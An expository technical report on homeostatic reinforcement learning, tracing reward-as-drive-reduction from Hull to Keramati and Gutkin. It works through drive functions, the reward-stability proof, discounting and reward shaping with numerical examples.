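# Homeostatic reinforcement learning as a formal basis for coupling agents' internal states

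## Homeostasis, drive and learning from reward

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a theory of motivation, and a method of training artificial agents, in which reward is the relief of a need. The agent has a real or simulated body with internal variables such as energy, temperature or water. Each variable has a value at which the body works best, and the agent receives reward when its variables move closer to those values. Computational neuroscientists developed the theory to explain how animals learn to feed, drink and keep warm. Robotics and AI researchers have since used it to train machines.

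An agent of this kind gets no reward from helping others. A meal is rewarding because it relieves the agent's own hunger, and a second agent's hunger makes no difference. Some researchers have therefore tried adding the second agent's need to the first agent's own, so that feeding the second agent is also rewarding, and they describe the result as a kind of empathy. How such an agent behaves, and whether "empathy" is the right word for it, depend on what "need" and "reward" mean in the theory. Those ideas come from physiology, machine learning and a theory that psychologists had largely abandoned decades earlier.

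### Homeostasis and negative feedback

Homeostasis means keeping internal variables within a range that lets a system go on functioning. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in the 1920s and popularized it in *The Wisdom of the Body*, a book about how the body holds its temperature, blood sugar and water content steady as outside conditions change.

People usually explain how a system manages this by negative feedback, using a thermostat as the example. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C and the room is at 17°C. The set point is 20°C and the deviation is 3°C, which is also a deficit because the room is below the set point. The thermostat switches on the boiler, the room warms, and the deviation shrinks until the room reaches 20°C and the boiler goes off. The feedback is "negative" because the response works against the deviation that triggered it. A thermostat wired backwards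 would heat a room that was already too warm, making the deviation larger.

A thermostat has a single, fixed response. In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a more flexible machine, the homeostat. Whenever a variable left its bounds, the machine's four linked units changed their own settings at random until they reached a stable arrangement.

Changing settings at random is a poor way to find food, however. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, criticize negative-feedback models of the hypothalamus, the brain region that monitors hunger, thirst and temperature, on similar grounds. These models end in a command like "go eat" but don't explain how an animal turns that command into a long series of movements through changing, partly known surroundings. To do that, a hungry rat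 must have learned where the food is and how to get it.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this kind of trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, which is the part of its situation that matters for the task, and takes an *action*. The action leads to a new state and a *reward*, a number that is positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions in each state. For a rat in a box with a lever and a signal light, the states might be "light on" and "light off", the actions "press" and "wait", and the reward 1 for each food pellet.

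The aim is to find the policy that brings in the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the total to maximise is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If γ is 0.9, a pellet now is worth 1 and a pellet ten steps away is worth about 0.35. An agent with γ near 0 takes the closest reward, but it becomes willing to wait longer for a larger one as γ approaches 1.

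Most of the learning comes from the gap between the reward the agent expected and the reward it got, known as the reward prediction error. In the simplest scheme the agent keeps an estimate of what each action will bring, and after each try it moves the estimate part of the way towards the result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − reward expected)

Here α is the learning rate. If α = 0.2 and a rat at first expects nothing from the lever, the first pellet produces an error of 1 and raises the estimate to 0.2. The second raises it to 0.36 and the third to 0.49. After twenty pellets the estimate is about 0.99 and the error is close to zero. If the experimenter then disconnects the lever, the error becomes negative and the estimate falls back toward 0.

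Fuller versions add the discounted value of the next state to the reward just received before making the comparison, so value spreads back to earlier states. If having a pellet within reach is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a light that reliably comes on one step earlier acquires a value of 0.9, even though the light itself provides no food. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry the prediction error, which is one reason people who study animals became interested in the mathematics.

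This leaves open what counts as a reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that in standard reinforcement learning, the model's designer decides this in advance. This is easy for a chess program, where a win can be 1 and a loss −1, but an animal has no designer to assign its rewards. Defining reward as whatever animals seek would make the claim that animals seek reward circular, a problem that Keramati and Gutkin also raise.

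A fixed reward also fails to reflect that food is worth more to a hungry animal. In the lever box above, a pellet is worth 1 both to a starving rat and to one that has just eaten its fill. Several modellers addressed this by multiplying the reward by the animal's level of deprivation. This works to some extent, but it does not explain why the reward should depend on deprivation in that way.

Classical homeostatic theory, by contrast, specifies what the animal needs but mostly doesn't explain how the animal learns to get it. A natural solution is to derive the reward from the need. A psychologist proposed a version of this in the 1940s, before reinforcement learning was a field of computer science.

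### Hull's drive-reduction theory

Clark Hull (1884–1952), who worked at Yale, wanted psychology to look like physics. Beach (1959), a fellow psychologist, writes in the memoir *Clark Leonard Hull* that Hull bought a copy of Newton's *Principia* and studied it thoroughly, and that by about 1930 he had concluded that a moderate number of ordinary equations would account for all behaviour. Hull expected social behaviour to follow from the same equations as the behaviour of a single animal. The main result of this programme was *Principles of Behavior* (1943).

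The theory starts from a *need*, a departure of the body from its best condition, such as a lack of food or water. The need produces a *drive*, a state that pushes the animal into activity. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, notes that drive theorists typically thought of this state as unpleasant, something the animal acts to get rid of. Eventually the animal does something that reduces the drive, as when a rat presses a bar and gets food. The reduction strengthens the link between the situation and what the rat had just done. Hull called the strength of this link *habit strength*.

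Reinforcement by a fall in drive is useful because hunger comes back. An animal that repeats what ended its hunger yesterday will tend to end it again today, and it needs no foresight to do so. Pleasure plays no part in this, or only as the absence of something bad.

Hull kept revising the details of his system. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a full restatement dated November 1949, he locates the reinforcing event in a drop in the "receptor discharge characteristic of a need". This discharge is the sensory signal of the need, and it can change without the need itself changing. On this wording, anything that reduces the signal should reinforce behaviour, whether or not the body is better off.

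Parts of the 1949 postulates resemble modern reinforcement learning. Habit strength grows with the number of reinforced trials N as 1 − 10^(−aN), where a is a constant. If a is 0.03, habit strength is 0.50 after ten reinforcements, 0.75 after twenty and 0.87 after thirty. Each trial closes about 7% of the remaining gap, so the curve has the same shape as the one in the prediction-error example above. The tendency to respond falls exponentially with delay, as it would with a discount factor. Under a corollary, a neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies reinforcement, such as the signal light, becomes a reinforcer itself.

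The resemblance is limited. Hull's habit strength rises towards 1 whatever the size of the meal, so it is not a prediction of reward, and his system does not include a comparison between expected and received reward. The amount of food enters as a separate multiplier.

### Why drive multiplies habit

Hull multiplied drive by habit strength. Leaving out other factors, E = D × H, where D is drive, H is habit strength and E is the strength of the resulting tendency to respond. The animal acts only if E exceeds a threshold. Brown (1961), in *The Motivation of Behavior*, a textbook broadly sympathetic to Hull, explains that multiplication accounts for why animals often fail to do things they plainly know how to do. When drive is zero, the animal does nothing however strong the habit is, and the habit is still there when drive returns. If drive and habit were added instead, a well-trained rat with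 no drive would still have the full strength of its habit and should keep pressing the bar.

Because drive multiplies every habit by the same amount, it also cannot change which habit is strongest, and the strongest habit determines the response. Brown gives the example of a rat with a habit of strength 10 for the left bar and 5 for the right. At a drive of 2 the two tendencies are 20 and 10, a difference of 10. At a drive of 4 they are 40 and 20, a difference of 20. A hungrier rat should therefore favour its better-practised bar more heavily, which agrees with Ramond's 1954 results from rats trained at 22 and at 4 hours without food. By the same logic, extra hunger should make performance worse when the better-practised response is the wrong one.

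Hull left his experiments to others, mainly students and assistants, and his theory soon attracted psychologists elsewhere. One of the plainest tests, described by Brown, came from Koch and Daniel in 1945. They deprived rats of food for 22 hours and trained them to press a bar for it until the response was firmly established. Then they let the rats eat until they were full, put them back with the bar, and counted presses until each rat went five minutes without pressing. The median for the 32 rats was a single press.

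In Hull's terms, the rats had kept the habit, but a habit can fail to produce a response when drive is low. Brown illustrates this with invented numbers. A habit of 5 times a drive of 10 gives 50, enough for a response, while the same habit with a drive of 1 gives only 5, which may fall below the threshold.

The result fits the theory, but it only concerns how drive affects the performance of an existing habit. It does not test the claim that the fall in drive built the habit, which is the part that matters for a theory of reward. Koch and Daniel also noticed a problem with their result. Hull treated drive as one general quantity to which every need contributes, and these rats had gone without sex as well as food. Filling their stomachs should therefore have left enough drive to keep them pressing. Brown suggests that extreme fullness made the rats inclined to rest. That may be right, but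 this kind of explanation can explain away many failed predictions.

In a 1952 experiment that bears more closely on learning, Teel trained four groups of rats in a T-shaped maze after 1, 7, 15 or 22 hours without food, forcing each rat to run to both sides equally often. All four groups learned the correct side equally fast. Kenneth Spence, a close associate of Hull's, showed that the multiplication rule could be consistent with this result, but only if runs to the unrewarded side had built up as much habit as runs to the food. Hull would have rejected that assumption, because he held that habits grow only through reinforcement. Spence's explanation therefore keeps the multiplication rule but gives up Hull's claim about reinforcement, the claim that the modern theory has adopted.

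The meaning of "drive" has also changed. For Hull, drive was a push that shows up in behaviour. He described it as rising for about three hours without food, levelling off, then climbing to a maximum at around 59 hours and falling back to the threshold of responding at around 100, as starvation exhausts the animal. In the modern theory, drive measures distance from the set point, and Yoshida and colleagues require it to keep increasing as the body moves further away. A rat that has gone 100 hours without food therefore has almost no drive in Hull's sense but a very large drive in theirs.

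### Decline and revival

Drive reduction was the dominant theory of motivation in psychology during the 1940s and 1950s. Beach thought Hull's system might have provoked more controversy and experiments than any other psychological theory of the century, but added that it would not survive unchanged, as Hull had known. Drive reduction lost support from the 1960s on, as experiments with stomach tubes and brain electrodes separated reward from drive reduction. Most researchers moved to incentive theories, in which, as Berridge explains, hunger works mainly by making food more attractive.

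The revival came from computational neuroscience. In 2011 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin presented a reinforcement learning theory of homeostatic regulation at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and in 2014 they published the much fuller account that later work mostly builds on. They kept Hull's idea that a fall in drive rewards an animal, but replaced habit strength and its multiplier with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that receives the fall in drive as its reward.

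For the next decade, the research dealt mainly with single agents looking after themselves. Yoshida and Man presented the first simulations to couple two agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), where they added a partner's drive to an agent's own. They published a longer version, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, in mid-2025. They call each agent a homeostat, after Ashby's machine.

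## The drive function and reward as its reduction

To add a partner's drive to an agent's own, a designer first needs drive to be a number. Keramati and Gutkin get that number from geometry. They treat each internal variable as one dimension of a *homeostatic space*, so for an animal that regulates only energy and water, the state of the body at any moment is a point on a plane. They write this point as H = (h₁, h₂, …), with one value for each variable, and the set point as H∗ = (h₁∗, h₂∗, …). Drive is the distance between the two points:

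D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ∗ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The drive function raises the absolute deviation of each variable from its setpoint to the power n, sums the results and takes the m-th root. When n = m = 2, this is Euclidean distance. The formula has no separate weights for the variables, so their units affect how much each one counts. For example, measuring temperature in tenths of a degree instead of degrees makes it count for much more.

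Eating or drinking moves the body to a new point. If K lists how much an outcome adds to each variable, the body goes from H to H + K, and the reward is the fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here K is the outcome's real effect on the body, which an animal usually has to estimate from taste and smell before digestion.

### A worked example

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) used n = 4 and m = 2 for simulated agents that had to keep four variables steady. These values also make the arithmetic easy.

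Suppose a rat's energy is 3 units below its set point and its water level is exactly right. Its drive is the square root of 3⁴, which is 9. A pellet that adds one unit of energy reduces the deficit to 2 and the drive to 4, so the reward is 5. The next pellet reduces the deficit to 1 and gives a reward of 3, and the one after that gives a reward of 1. At the set point, another pellet would give a reward of −1. If a rat with a deficit of 1 swallows three units at once, it ends up with a surplus of 2. Its drive rises from 1 to 4, so its reward is −3.

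If the rat with an energy deficit of 3 is also 3 units short of water, its drive starts at √(81 + 81), or 12.73. The first pellet lowers the drive to √(16 + 81), or 9.85, so the reward is 2.88 instead of 5, even though the pellet reduces the energy deficit by the same amount as before.

An outcome can also reduce one deficit and increase another. A salty pellet that adds a unit of energy and uses up a unit of water gives a reward of 4.88 to the rat that is only hungry. For the rat that is equally hungry and thirsty, the pellet leaves an energy deficit of 2 and a water deficit of 4, and the reward is −3.76.

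The body also uses up energy and water between meals, so simulations usually calculate reward from the change in drive between one time step and the next, whatever caused it. If the rat does nothing while its energy deficit grows from 2 to 3, it receives a reward of −5. Because the same pellet can produce a reward of 5, 1 or −1, the agent has to consider its internal variables as well as its surroundings. Even with only ten levels of energy, ten levels of water and 36 locations, there are 3,600 possible states.

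### Four properties of the reward

When n > m > 1, the reward has four properties that Keramati and Gutkin match to animal behaviour. They state these properties for a body below its set point. The same results hold in mirror image above the set point, because the formula uses only the size of a deviation.

Larger doses are more rewarding, as long as they don't overshoot the setpoint. From an energy deficit of 3, one unit gives a reward of 5, two give 8 and three give 9, but four give only 8. Supporting evidence comes from experiments in which each successive reward requires more lever presses than the last. Rats will press more times for a single reward before giving up when the reward is larger.

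Deprivation raises the reward from a given dose. A one-unit pellet gives a reward of 1 at a deficit of 1 and 5 at a deficit of 3, and in the same kind of experiment hungrier rats will do more to get food. Deprivation also makes further losses worse. Going from a deficit of 1 to 2 gives a reward of −3, while going from 3 to 4 gives −7.

Unrelated needs lower an outcome's reward, as thirst did for the pellet above. Thirst impairs animals' learned responses for food, a lack of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, compares such needs to cake and coffee, which economists call complements because each is worth more when the other is available. Under Hull's theory, thirst would instead add to a rat's general drive and make it press harder for food.

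This interference between needs can be severe. For a rat with an energy deficit of 1 and a water deficit of 3, a unit of food gives a reward of 0.055 and a unit of water gives 4.93, about 90 times as much. If the two needs did not interact, the ratio would be 5 to 1. An agent with these settings will mostly neglect its small needs until it has dealt with the largest one.

The last property is risk aversion. Each extra unit of food adds less reward than the one before, so the reward curve is concave, which in economics implies a preference for certainty. At a deficit of 3, a guaranteed unit of food gives a reward of 5. A coin toss between two units and nothing gives the same average amount of food but an average reward of only 4. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average supply of energy, one riskier than the other. It learned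 to prefer the safer compartment.

Yoshida and colleagues also describe the agents as loss-averse and the reward as compatible with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses, but the match is only partial. At a deficit of 2, gaining a unit gives a reward of 3 and losing one gives a penalty of 5, so losses do weigh more. But prospect theory also holds that people will often gamble to avoid a sure loss. This agent would choose the sure loss of one unit, with its penalty of 5, over a coin toss between losing two units and losing none, which has an average penalty of 6. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledged in 2014 that their drive function does not reproduce the different attitudes to risk that people show towards gains and losses.

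In the 2011 paper, they also warned against applying the four properties to money or social rewards, which don't seem to have a regulatory system behind them. In 2014, they still listed social rewards as an open problem.

### Choosing n and m

When only one variable is off its set point, drive is the deviation raised to the power n/m, so this ratio determines how steeply drive rises. If n is larger than m, the curve bends upwards, which produces both the effect of deprivation and the aversion to risk. The value of m determines whether needs interfere with one another. Taking the m-th root compresses large totals more than small ones, so a deficit elsewhere in the body reduces the value of any one improvement. When m = 1, no root is taken, so needs do not interfere.

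The table gives the reward for each unit of energy under three settings.

| Change in energy deficit | n = 4, m = 2, water at set point | n = 4, m = 2, water deficit 3 | n = 2, m = 1, any water level | n = m = 2, water at set point | n = m = 2, water deficit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 5 | 2.88 | 5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 to 1 | 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 1 to 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |

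Under Euclidean distance, a rat that is only hungry gets the same reward from every pellet until it is full. The reward from a pellet depends on how hungry the rat is only if a second need is also unmet.

Designers still choose different drive functions. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives an agent in a simulated grid world three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need grows over time on a scale from 0 to 1, and drive is the sum of their squares, which corresponds to n = 2 and m = 1. The reward for picking up a key therefore doesn't depend on how strong the need to open doors is.

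The 2011 and 2014 papers give the same formula but different conditions on n and m. The 2014 condition, n > m > 1, is the right one. The 2011 condition, m > n > 2, allows n = 3 and m = 4, but with those values a pellet yields a reward of 0.60 at a deficit of 3 and 1 at a deficit of 1, so the hungrier rat would get less out of it. The 2014 paper wrongly describes n = m = 1 as Euclidean distance, when that setting just adds up the deviations. Yoshida and colleagues use m for the power and n for the root, so their condition, m > n > 1, means the same as the 2014 one.

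Keramati and Gutkin picked the range of n and m that yields the four properties, but many other upward-curving functions would also yield most of them. The animal evidence therefore supports a general shape for the drive function much more than this particular formula.

### Drive as surprise

Drive also has an interpretation in terms of probability. In information theory, the *surprise* of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p, so rare events have high surprise. Suppose that evolution has confined a species to a narrow range of bodily states, and that p(H) is the probability of finding one of its members in state H. Keramati and Gutkin propose that p(H) is proportional to e^(−D(H)). Taking logarithms gives

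D(H) = −ln p(H)

apart from a constant, which cancels out of the reward because the reward is a difference between two drives. A starving animal is then in a very improbable state for its species, and a meal is rewarding because it moves the animal to a more probable one.

With n = 4, m = 2 and a single variable, drive is the square of the deviation, so p(H) is a bell curve centred on the set point. Going from a deficit of 3 to a deficit of 2 gives a reward of 5, which means the second state is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the first. Surprise here differs from everyday surprise. A rat that has gone hungry all week may expect to be hungry tomorrow, but its hunger still counts as surprising if members of its species are rarely that hungry.

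The idea links homeostatic reinforcement learning to the free-energy account of the brain, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that organisms act to minimise surprise. In the free-energy account, the organism does this through approximate Bayesian inference, and the concept of reward is redundant. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent has to calculate a reward and learn from it which actions to take. Its behaviour can therefore go wrong because of weaknesses in its learning algorithm, whereas a free-energy agent is limited by the simplifying assumptions that make its inference manageable. Keramati and Gutkin put the two at different levels of explanation, with free energy describing the problem that the organism solves and their own theory describing a procedure for solving it.

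The equation by itself is weak evidence for either theory. Almost any drive function yields a probability distribution in this way, so testing the claim requires measuring how often animals occupy each state. Common states are also not obviously good ones, since a parasite may infect most members of a species and still shorten their lives.

*Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) avoids that difficulty by deriving the reward from the probability that an agent survives for many time steps. Simulated agents with this reward learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their variables stable.

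### Multiplying reward by deprivation

The older rule, which multiplies a fixed reward by the animal's level of deprivation, approximates the fall in drive. For a small outcome, this fall is roughly the slope of the drive function times the size of the outcome. When drive is the square of a deficit d, the slope is 2d, so a dose k gives a reward of about 2dk, which is proportional to both deprivation and dose, as in the older rule. The exact reward is d² − (d − k)² = 2dk − k².

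The multiplicative rule omits the k² term, which hardly matters for small doses. At a deficit of 1, a dose of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.2 under the multiplicative rule and 0.19 under the exact one. A dose of 1 gives 2 under the multiplicative rule and 1 under the exact one. A dose of 2 leaves the animal as far above its set point as it was below, so the exact reward is zero, while the multiplicative rule gives 4. Keramati and Gutkin suggest using this difference as a test. If they are right, the value of a meal to a slightly hungry animal should rise with its size and then fall, whereas under the multiplicative rule it would rise linearly. Because it is linear, the multiplicative rule also can't account for risk aversion, and a multiplier that depends on only one need omits interference from other needs.

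van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, derive the same pair of rules from a drive of half the squared deficit. They treat the term that grows with deprivation as the benefit of an action and the squared term as its cost. One of their examples is salt, which animals find rewarding when they are short of sodium and extremely unpleasant when they aren't. The exact rule produces this reversal without further assumptions, since any dose is an overshoot for an animal at its set point. Zhang and colleagues had modelled the effect of bodily state as a multiplier that is never negative. Multiplying by such a number cannot make an unpleasant taste pleasant, so they needed a second rule, which adds the logarithm of the multiplier instead.

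Some data cannot distinguish between the two rules. Van Swieten and Bogacz used the multiplicative rule to reproduce the main pattern in dopamine recordings from animals with and without a sodium deficit.

Keramati and Gutkin use multiplication themselves when they discuss habits. A habit stores how good an action has been but not which outcome made it good, so the animal cannot work out a new value when its needs change. The 2011 paper proposes that the animal scales all its stored values by the ratio of its new drive to its old one, much as Hull multiplied every habit by drive. A rat that becomes hungry would then work harder for water as well as for food. The correction is rough. If an energy deficit doubles from 2 to 4, drive quadruples, and the stored value of a pellet rises from 3 to 12, although the pellet is now worth 7.

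### A separate learner for each need

A standard agent learns from one reward that combines all its needs, while a modular agent has a separate learner for each need and combines their recommendations only when it chooses an action.

Dulberg and colleagues compared the two designs in a grid world with a different resource concentrated near each corner. The agent had four internal variables, one per resource, which started at 0.5 and had set points of 5. All four fell slightly with every step, so an agent that stayed in one corner would satisfy one need while the others grew.

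The standard agent had a single neural network, and its reward was the fall in the joint drive, with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent had four smaller networks with about the same total number of parameters. Each network had access to the same surroundings and all four variables, but its reward depended on only one variable. Each network estimated the value of moving in each direction, and the agent usually took the direction with the highest summed estimate. For example, if the food network gives north 5 and east 4, the water network gives north 0 and east 4, and the other two give both directions 0, the totals are 5 for north and 8 for east, so the agent usually goes east.

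The standard agent needed a long initial period of random movement to do well. The modular agent did at least as well as the best standard agents with almost no random movement. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one network's estimates dominate the choice of direction, the other networks learn about places that their own estimates would not have led the agent to, so the agent explores without deliberate randomness.

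Another experiment tested how the agents coped with a sudden change by fixing one variable at 20, far above its set point, halfway through the 30,000 steps of training. The standard agent's control of the other three variables deteriorated and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

Part of this difference probably comes from the reward rather than the number of networks. With one variable stuck 15 units from its set point, the joint drive cannot fall below 225, and interference shrinks every other reward. Correcting a deficit of 1 in another variable then yields a reward of about 0.002 instead of 1. The modular agent avoids this because the drive in each module is just the square of one deviation, so together the modules amount to an agent with n = 2 and m = 1. Measuring how much the modules themselves contribute would require giving a standard agent the same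 additive reward.

Dulberg and colleagues' follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compares the designs in a wider variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without added randomness and adapted better to change, and they continued to cope as the number of conflicting needs increased.

*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that also learns a separate value for each need, but the animal's current needs don't affect the learning. The model stores how much food and how much water to expect from each place, and multiplies these amounts by the animal's hunger and thirst at the moment of choice. Suppose one place offers 2 units of food and another 3 units of water. With a weight of 1 on food and 0.5 on water, the animal goes for the food, 2 against 1.5. If thirst raises the weight on water to 1, it switches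 to the water immediately, without further learning.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the reward is linear again. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that homeostatic reinforcement learning can explain why one need reduces the value of satisfying another. They object that its agents learn a single overall value, and so have to experience rewards again whenever their needs change. That is true of some learners but doesn't follow from the definition of reward. The 2011 paper also describes animals that remember which outcome an action brings and work out directly how much that outcome would reduce their current drive.

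## Why maximising the reward keeps the agent near its set point

An agent earns homeostatic reward by moving closer to its set point. A rat that stays at its set point all day earns nothing, while a rat that goes hungry and then eats earns some reward with every pellet. It therefore isn't obvious that maximising reward will keep an agent near its set point. Keramati and Gutkin stated in 2011 that the two aims are the same, and their 2014 paper sets out a proof. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but it depends on conditions that not every simulation meets.

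### The proof

Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. The reward on the first step is D₀ − D₁, on the next D₁ − D₂, and the discounted total is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once at the end of a step and once at the start of the next, where it carries an extra factor of γ. D₁ appears as −D₁ and as +γD₁, which add up to −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ contributes −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting the terms gives

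total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, its starting drive, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so it can raise the total only by lowering the bracketed term, the discounted sum of all later drives. The policy that earns the most reward is therefore also the one with the least discounted deviation from the set point. If outcomes are random, the equation holds for each possible sequence of events and therefore for their average.

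For example, a rat might have an energy deficit of 3, a drive equal to the square of the deficit, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If it eats one pellet on each of the next three steps and then stays full, its drive falls from 9 to 4, then 1, then 0. The rewards are 5, 3 and 1, which add up to 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 8.51 after discounting. The equation gives the same total, 9 − 0.1 × (4 + 0.9). If the rat waits one step before eating, the total drops to 7.66.

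The weights in the equation, 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, add up to 1. The total reward is therefore the agent's present drive, D₀, minus a weighted average of its future drives, with the nearest ones counting most.

### What the result requires and what it guarantees

Keramati and Gutkin prove the result for paths that finish at the set point, where the remaining drive is zero. A living body doesn't stay there, because it keeps using energy. For the result to hold over an endless life, discounting has to shrink later drives faster than they grow. Any limit on how far the internal variables can stray is enough to ensure this. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) assume such a limit in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, on the grounds that a body that strays too far either corrects itself automatically or dies.

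The reward must also equal the fall in drive, with nothing added. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's needs. Suppose the bonus is 2 and each mouthful adds one unit of energy. At the set point, another mouthful raises the drive from 0 to 1, so the reward would be −1 without the bonus but is +1 with it. An agent that judges each mouthful by its immediate reward therefore eats this one and stops one unit above the set point, because the next would raise the drive from 1 to 4, giving a reward of −3 + 2 = −1. In their simulations, agents with access to such food settled above the set point.

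Even when the conditions hold, an agent that keeps its average drive low can still have a high drive at some moments. Yoshida and colleagues use fever as an example: a rise in temperature takes one variable away from its set point for a while but helps bring others back. Suppose a sick animal has a drive of 4. It can stay at 4, or it can run a fever that takes the drive to 9 for one step and to 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9, the fever gives an average future drive of 1.8, so the animal should accept it. With γ = 0.5, the average is 5, so an animal that maximises its reward stays sick. The two options are equally good at γ = 0.625.

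The protection therefore depends on the discount factor γ. An agent with a low γ gives little weight to future deviations, so it can minimise its discounted deviation and still starve later.

The equation also applies to the suboptimal policies that learning agents usually find. If two policies start from the same drive and one collects 0.5 less total reward, its average future drive is exactly 0.5 higher. An agent that collects nearly the maximum reward therefore stays nearly as close to its set point as possible, in the discounted sense.

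eLife, the journal that published the 2014 paper, also published its reviews. One reviewer objected to Keramati and Gutkin's statement that they had proved reward-seeking and physiological stability to be equivalent, because they had built the connection into their definition of drive. That seems fair. The proof settles what an ideal agent with this reward would do, and it can't show that animals have this reward.

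### Why γ has to be below 1

If γ = 1, the drive at the end of one step cancels with the same drive at the start of the next, so the total reward after T steps is D₀ − D_T, regardless of the drives in between.

A rat with an energy deficit of 2 will eat one unit and burn one unit, in whichever order it chooses. If it eats first, its drive goes from 4 to 1 and back to 4. If it burns energy first, its drive goes from 4 to 9 and back to 4. Without discounting, both orders are worth 0. With γ = 0.9, eating first is worth 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 and burning first is worth −5 + 4.5 = −0.5. Keramati and Gutkin list the testable prediction that an animal given one outcome that reduces deviation and one that increases it should take the helpful one first.

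An hour's walk in the hills, from a drop-off point to a pickup point, illustrates the role of discounting. Height stands for drive, so a step down is rewarding and a step up is punishing. A walker who discounts goes down at once, stays at the bottom as long as possible, and climbs to the pickup point at the end. For a walker who doesn't discount, every climb cancels an equal descent, so all routes between the two points are worth the same, including one over a dangerous summit.

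However, they make a slip in wording when they write that, without discounting, the summed height depends only on the two endpoints. This is true only of the summed changes in height. A walker trying to minimise the sum of heights would still head for the valley, because an hour at 100 metres adds less to the sum than an hour at 300 metres.

The slip matters because Keramati and Gutkin use this argument to explain why animals discount. They argue that without discounting, seeking reward would not keep the body stable. But an agent penalised at each step for its *level* of drive would stay near its set point over a fixed period without discounting, so the need for discounting comes from rewarding changes in drive rather than from homeostasis itself.

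Two reviewers of the first version had raised related doubts. One, writing as the originator of the free-energy principle, pointed out that in standard optimal control the path matters even without discounting. The other objected that the undiscounted sum treats a rise in an animal's temperature to 45°C and a return to 37°C as harmless, when an animal that reached 45°C would not recover. This reviewer thought that discounting solved a problem only the formalism had created, and that it was much more plausible that animals discount because the future is unpredictable. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that their explanation was the only possible one but kept the mathematical point.

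The 2014 paper also says that the results hold for any form of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights on successive rewards might be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This is only partly right. The path still matters, but the weight on each later drive is the drop from one discount weight to the next. Here the drops are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which shrink faster than the weights themselves. The two shrink at the same rate only under exponential discounting.

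An example constructed for this report shows that the equivalence can fail. An agent starts with a drive of 2 and can follow one of two paths. On the first, its drive stays at 2 for one step and then falls to zero (2, 2, 0). On the second, its drive falls to zero at once, later rises to 5, and then returns to zero (2, 0, 5, 0). With the hyperbolic weights, the first path earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 1.17, but the discounted deviation is 2 on the first and 2.5 on the second. The agent that maximises its reward therefore takes the path with more deviation.

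### The link to reward shaping

Machine learning has a closely related result about *reward shaping*, which means giving a learner extra rewards to guide it towards a goal it would otherwise take a long time to find. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes, traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who taught animals complex behaviour in simple steps.

Extra rewards can lead an agent to learn unintended behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

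*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over a long run, nearly all of these terms cancel, as in the proof above, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change. The paper also proves that any other kind of extra reward can make a wrong policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

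To apply this to homeostatic reward, let the potential be minus the drive, so that states nearer the set point have a higher potential. The safe shaping reward is then D(t) − γD(t+1). The homeostatic reward differs from it only by a missing γ, so it splits as follows:

D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γD(t+1)] − (1 − γ)D(t+1)

The part in brackets is pure shaping and adds up to D₀ whatever the agent does, so the best policy depends only on the remaining term, a penalty proportional to the drive. Yoshida and colleagues credit work from 2024 with relating homeostatic reward to shaping.

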